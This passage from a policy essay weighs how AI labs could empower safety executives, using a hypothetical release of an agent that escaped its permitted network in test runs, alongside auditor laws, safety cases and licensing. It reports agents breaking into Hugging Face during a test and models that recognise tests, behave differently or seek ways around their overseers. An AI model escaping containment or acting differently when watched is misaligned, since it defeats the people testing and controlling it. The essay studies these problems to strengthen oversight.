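Models also change much faster than aircraft. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1. At that pace, a yearly audit would mostly describe models the company had already replaced.

Another difference is that a model can do harm before its release. A reactor endangers nobody until it has fuel, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A safety executive who first sees a model when it is ready for customers may be months too late to prevent that harm.

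Safety researchers at AI labs often have the same skills as the people who develop the models. Researchers concerned with safety helped invent the method of training on human ratings that later made chatbots useful. This should help their status, because developers can't easily dismiss them as people who have never built anything. Their skills also let a lab move them to product work whenever it is short of developers, which Boeing could not easily do with a workplace safety adviser.

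Finally, only a few companies employ such researchers. Those companies might all avoid a researcher known for refusing, or they might compete to hire one because such researchers are scarce. Auditors come from the same small job market. The June version of California's AB 1405, as summarised by CalMatters, barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, but an auditor who hopes to apply there afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

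### A release planned for Friday

Suppose a lab's policy says that Ines, its vice-president for safety, must approve every release. The lab wants to launch a new agent on Friday. The agent left its permitted network three times in 200 test runs. The product team changes the agent's instructions, runs the test 50 more times, sees no escapes and sends Ines a form to sign.

Fifty clean runs are weak evidence that the change worked. If it had done nothing and the agent still escaped in 1.5 per cent of runs, the team would have had a 47 per cent chance of seeing no escapes (0.985⁵⁰). The team would need about 200 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

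If Ines's only power is to sign or refuse, she will probably sign. The head of product decides her bonus, she has seen only the team's summary, and the policy requires risk to be "acceptably low". She could sign in good faith, because 50 clean runs look reassuring to someone who wants the launch to go well.

If the board sets her pay, she can refuse without losing money, but she still has no good reason to. If she refuses on instinct, the chief executive will ask for evidence, and she will be less persuasive the next time.

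Having her own testers would change the argument, provided they had computing power that the product team couldn't take back. If they ran the test 200 times on Wednesday and found two escapes, that would show the repair hadn't worked. The head of product could reply that the last model was no better and customers coped, and nobody could tell from the phrase "acceptably low" which of them was right.

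A written standard might delay the launch. Suppose the lab had decided, before anyone saw a result, not to release an agent that escapes more than once in 1,000 runs. Two escapes in 200 runs is ten times that rate, so the chief executive has to delay the launch or change the standard. If he changes it shortly before the launch, the Illinois law will not stop him, because it gives a lab 30 days to publish a change to its safety policy and the reasons for it. By then the agent could have been in use for four weeks.

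So Ines also needs an outside body that can hold the release while it reviews her results. Without one, the most powerful person in the company decides whose tests were faulty. The outside body may still side with the chief executive. Her testers may have set up the network wrongly, so that both "escapes" led to a computer the agent was allowed to use, and in that case the launch should go ahead.

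If Ines could have only one of these protections, she should choose the testers. Even with secure pay, a strict standard and a regulator she could call, she might have signed in good faith if she had only the product team's 50 runs to go on, and nobody would have called the regulator.

### Approval, money and people

Sign-off authority worked for the Navy's submarines because programme managers couldn't bypass it, and because certifiers could limit a submarine's depth instead of keeping it in port. It worked less well at Boeing, where the company could sometimes bypass the designee and settle a dispute directly with FAA managers. At AI labs, the executives who receive a safety group's advice can usually still bypass the group by rejecting the advice or rewriting the policy.

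AI labs could meet the second condition more easily than the Navy did. A lab can cut an agent off from the internet, restrict a model to a few customers or reduce the number of copies running at once. Sign-off is therefore worth adopting, but the lab should need Ines's approval for its largest training runs and for wide internal use, as well as for release. When she has doubts about a model, she should usually give limited approval, which is easier for her to give than a refusal and easier for the company to accept.

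Separate funding is simpler. NASA's safety offices were weak partly because the programmes they checked funded them. At a lab, the scarce resource is computing power, and OpenAI's dispute over the fifth of its computing power that it had promised to a safety team suggests that a promise from executives is not enough. At the start of each year, a board could reserve a share for safety tests and let no one else use it without the board's consent. It could also stop product managers from setting safety staff's pay. Safety staff should still work near the developers, because Boeing's designees became isolated when the company separated them from the designers.

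AI labs are unusually well placed to try rotation because developers and safety researchers share so many skills. A developer could spend a year on Ines's team with little retraining. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center won respect when engineers whom the programmes already trusted produced useful results. Rotation becomes difficult at the end of the year, when a developer about to rejoin a product team has to decide whether to delay its launch. Senior people outside that team should therefore decide the developer's next job. Labs could start rotation immediately, but they shouldn't expect it to protect anyone in a serious dispute. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had plenty of expertise and good access to its leaders.

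### Licences and lawsuits

Reactor operators can take an examination because engineers understand reactors well enough to write questions with correct answers. Nobody could write such an examination for AI safety that would still be useful in two years.

In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), John Knight and Nancy Leveson opposed licensing software engineers under the American system for professional engineers, partly because its general examinations had little to do with software. The body that sets those examinations introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so the low number doesn't prove that the examination was useless. A licence would have one advantage for Ines, who could tell the chief executive that signing would end her career. But that works only if a rule clearly forbids her to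 sign, so the rule would have to come before the licence. For now it makes more sense to license auditors than researchers.

Personal liability has worked better against concealment than against bad judgement, and the cases of the security chiefs at Uber and SolarWinds suggest that it can also discourage people from putting warnings in writing. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that an AI audit could be used as evidence in an investigation or lawsuit, and advises labs to review how legal privilege applies to it. If lawyers apply privilege too broadly, they could keep the most candid findings from the people who need them.

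New York's financial regulator avoids some of this by requiring both the chief executive and the security chief to sign the yearly statement. AI labs should do the same for safety statements. They should not make a safety executive personally liable for every accident, because a careful person would then refuse the job.

### Who would take Ines's side

The NRC's backing helped quality assurance staff at nuclear sites most when the agency was willing to hold up a finished plant. An AI regulator would need to be equally willing to intervene, with the legal power to do so and the technical staff to judge when it should. No US arrangement in force in November 2026 provides all three.

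| Arrangement | State in November 2026 | What it adds | Help for someone like Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Signed in July, with audits from 2028 | A yearly outside audit and protected ways to report danger | The most direct, but no power to stop a release |
| California's two auditor laws | Signed, with SB 813 in effect from January 2027 | A registry and standards for auditors | Indirect |
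| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | A published safety policy and incident reports | Little |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Demands for information, tests and restrictions on a model | Potentially strong |
| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | A route to the board, if the company keeps its word |
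| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September | Outsiders working inside the lab | Depends on what they may see and publish |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to addressing status. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. An auditor must assess each company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An auditor could meet this requirement by just copying out Ines's title and reporting line, but would then miss the difference between Ruth and Martin. It would be better to ask which releases Ines had questioned and what happened next.

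The auditor may not have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab may not tie the fee to the result. But the lab still chooses and pays the auditor. It may also redact trade secrets and security details from the report, and under the text, state officials receive a redacted copy.

The Act bans retaliation against employees who work on the risk of serious incidents and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone in the company with power over the problem. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. These rules would help one of Ines's testers if Ines ignored a warning. They might not have helped the researchers OpenAI dismissed, because that dispute was about conversations with people who were neither officials nor colleagues.

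The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says these whistleblower protections start in 2028. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives January 2027 as the Act's general starting date, and the text sets no later date for the protections.

Illinois also has a high threshold for reporting. Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve injury, death or damage on a catastrophic scale. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would apparently count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even the larger fine is at most 0.6 per cent of any covered company's revenue.

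California has started with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors, CIO Dive reports. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. The June version of AB 1405 also protected an audit firm's employees from retaliation, which would help a junior auditor who finds a problem more than it would help Ines.

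These laws may matter more once other states need competent auditors. Business groups quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The Illinois bill's House sponsor told CBS News that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. Firms are certainly willing to do audits for pay, but few can have much experience of judging whether a model might escape its developer's control. MLex (2026) expects California's laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits.

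According to Cooley, New York's law requires labs to publish and follow a safety policy, report serious incidents and give the state the names of responsible contacts. It doesn't require an audit or a safety executive. The contacts help the regulator by answering its letters, but the role gives them no say over releases.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, companies should also give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. Ines could cite the code when asking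 for her 200 test runs. But she may work in California, and the Commission has been able to use these powers for a few months at most. A threat to make a developer withdraw a popular model is also believable only if officials would carry it out.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to "empower an internal team" to make sure its safety controls work and someone fixes any problems. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the people who operate the controls and from internal and external auditors.

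That would give Ines a way past the chief executive. However, the accord doesn't define "empower", and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. A company could comply by doing little more than naming an internal team and including a slide about it in the board's papers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, found a "giant loophole" in the accord's independent assessments and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is reasonable because each lab picks its own auditor.

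The accord does allow for later legislation. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, so by about the start of February 2027. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a draft bill that would create a licensing system for auditors, run by a federal centre, and require labs to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The centre could suspend bad auditors and refer a lab's violations to the Attorney General.

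Embedded evaluators might help sooner. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The nearest older equivalent is the NRC's resident inspector. An evaluator on site could hear about the 50 clean runs on Tuesday and ask why there weren't more.

But a resident inspector works for the government, while a lab that hosts evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. The regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June, quoted by the California committee, would give evaluators unredacted risk reports and access to the most capable models. Evaluators could also publish their disagreements with the company as long as they kept its secrets. Those would be good terms for embedded evaluators too. OpenAI's limits on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack show how much the terms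 of access can matter.

### Internal auditors, safety cases and licensed labs

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes a more formal role, a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It would check whether the lab's risk management works, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and receive complaints from whistleblowers. The team wouldn't approve models itself. At Ines's lab, it might discover that in eight of the last ten releases, product managers had rerun failed tests until they passed. Ines could miss that pattern while dealing with one release at a time.

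Schuett admits that internal audit slows work down, that management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. The last problem is probably the worst at an AI lab, because the people best able to recognise bad practice are also in demand as researchers. Rotation could help here too, if experienced researchers spent a year in audit.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments that a lab might make about a powerful model: that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that its controls are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy despite being capable, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The lab would have to say which argument it was relying on. If Ines's lab had claimed that its controls would contain the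 agent, everyone could have seen that two escapes damaged its case, even without a numerical limit.

British experience shows that safety cases can give false assurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the engineers who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. They missed serious fire hazards that they should have found. Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

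Clymer and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous. Writing the risk case would be a good job for Ines's team, and would appeal to talented researchers more than checking somebody else's document. It could still become a formality if the lab always allowed the same two days for it before a launch.

The most ambitious proposal is to license AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy the most capable models, and perhaps to develop them. A lab that could lose its licence would have a strong reason to listen to its safety engineers. The paper acknowledged that licensing could reduce competition and that companies might capture the regulator.

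Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such controls would concentrate power in the companies allowed to build the models and keep outsiders from studying them. OpenAI and Anthropic support the Illinois law, which will strengthen that suspicion, although they may support it because they think it is right. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), the head of a coalition of start-ups objects that audits are expensive for companies with few lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the Illinois audit. A licence to develop a model would be harder to confine to large companies, because a company would need it before earning that revenue.

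Requiring approval can also slow learning, including learning about safety. If every change to a training run needs three signatures, researchers will try fewer changes, and a repair may wait in the same queue as a new feature. Similarly, Amodei says he feared before 2025 that early laws would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. These are reasons to require few approvals and make them hard to evade. A lab could let researchers run small experiments freely and require Ines's signature only for decisions that greatly increase what a model can do or reach.

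### The case against the comparison

A critic could reject most of these lessons because the older industries became safe by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators recovered the wreckage, found the cause and changed the rules, and thousands of flights later they could tell from the number of accidents whether the changes had worked. The aviation industry could survive even a bad crash and learn from it. If a model caused a catastrophe on the scale that some of its developers fear, there might be no chance to learn from it and try again.

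Aviation and nuclear engineers also understood the parts they worked with. A wing bends the same way in a test as in flight, but researchers have found that some models can recognise a test and behave differently. A model may also look for ways around the people guarding it, which a reactor doesn't do. As labs automate their research, they will also rely on AI to check AI, and the AI doing the checking may share a fault with the AI it checks. On this view, a vice-president for safety, an auditor and a certificate would make a lab look like an airline without giving anyone the kind of knowledge that makes flying safe. The public might then trust the lab more than it should.

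Amodei accepts part of this. He thinks aircraft are the best comparison for now, but that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-usable nuclear material and may then need stricter controls. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and prefer making society more resilient to restricting who may build the models. If they are right, a licensing system copied from nuclear power would do a good deal of harm for little benefit.

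The critics are right that nobody can yet certify a model as safe in the way the FAA certifies an airliner. A law requiring such certification would be worse than one requiring only test results. Computer security is a better guide here than aviation, because security staff have never had a complete standard either, and they face opponents who adapt. They earned respect by finding flaws they could actually exploit, as Ines's testers did on Wednesday.

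The objection is weaker against lessons about people. Whether Ines can refuse without risking her job, run her own tests and reach the board doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the model. Those powers matter more when the model is poorly understood, because the lab will more often have to decide on weak evidence, and whoever controls the schedule will be tempted to treat a lack of proof of danger as a sign of safety. NASA's managers did this with Columbia, even though they understood a great deal about shuttles.

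If researchers never learn how to make a very powerful model safe, however, high status and a good test budget will only let Ines say more convincingly that it is unsafe. The lab would then have to stop, perhaps for years, while its competitors carried on. Neither the submarine certifiers nor Boeing's designees ever had to ask for such a halt, and Ines probably could not get one unless governments were willing to stop the competitors too.
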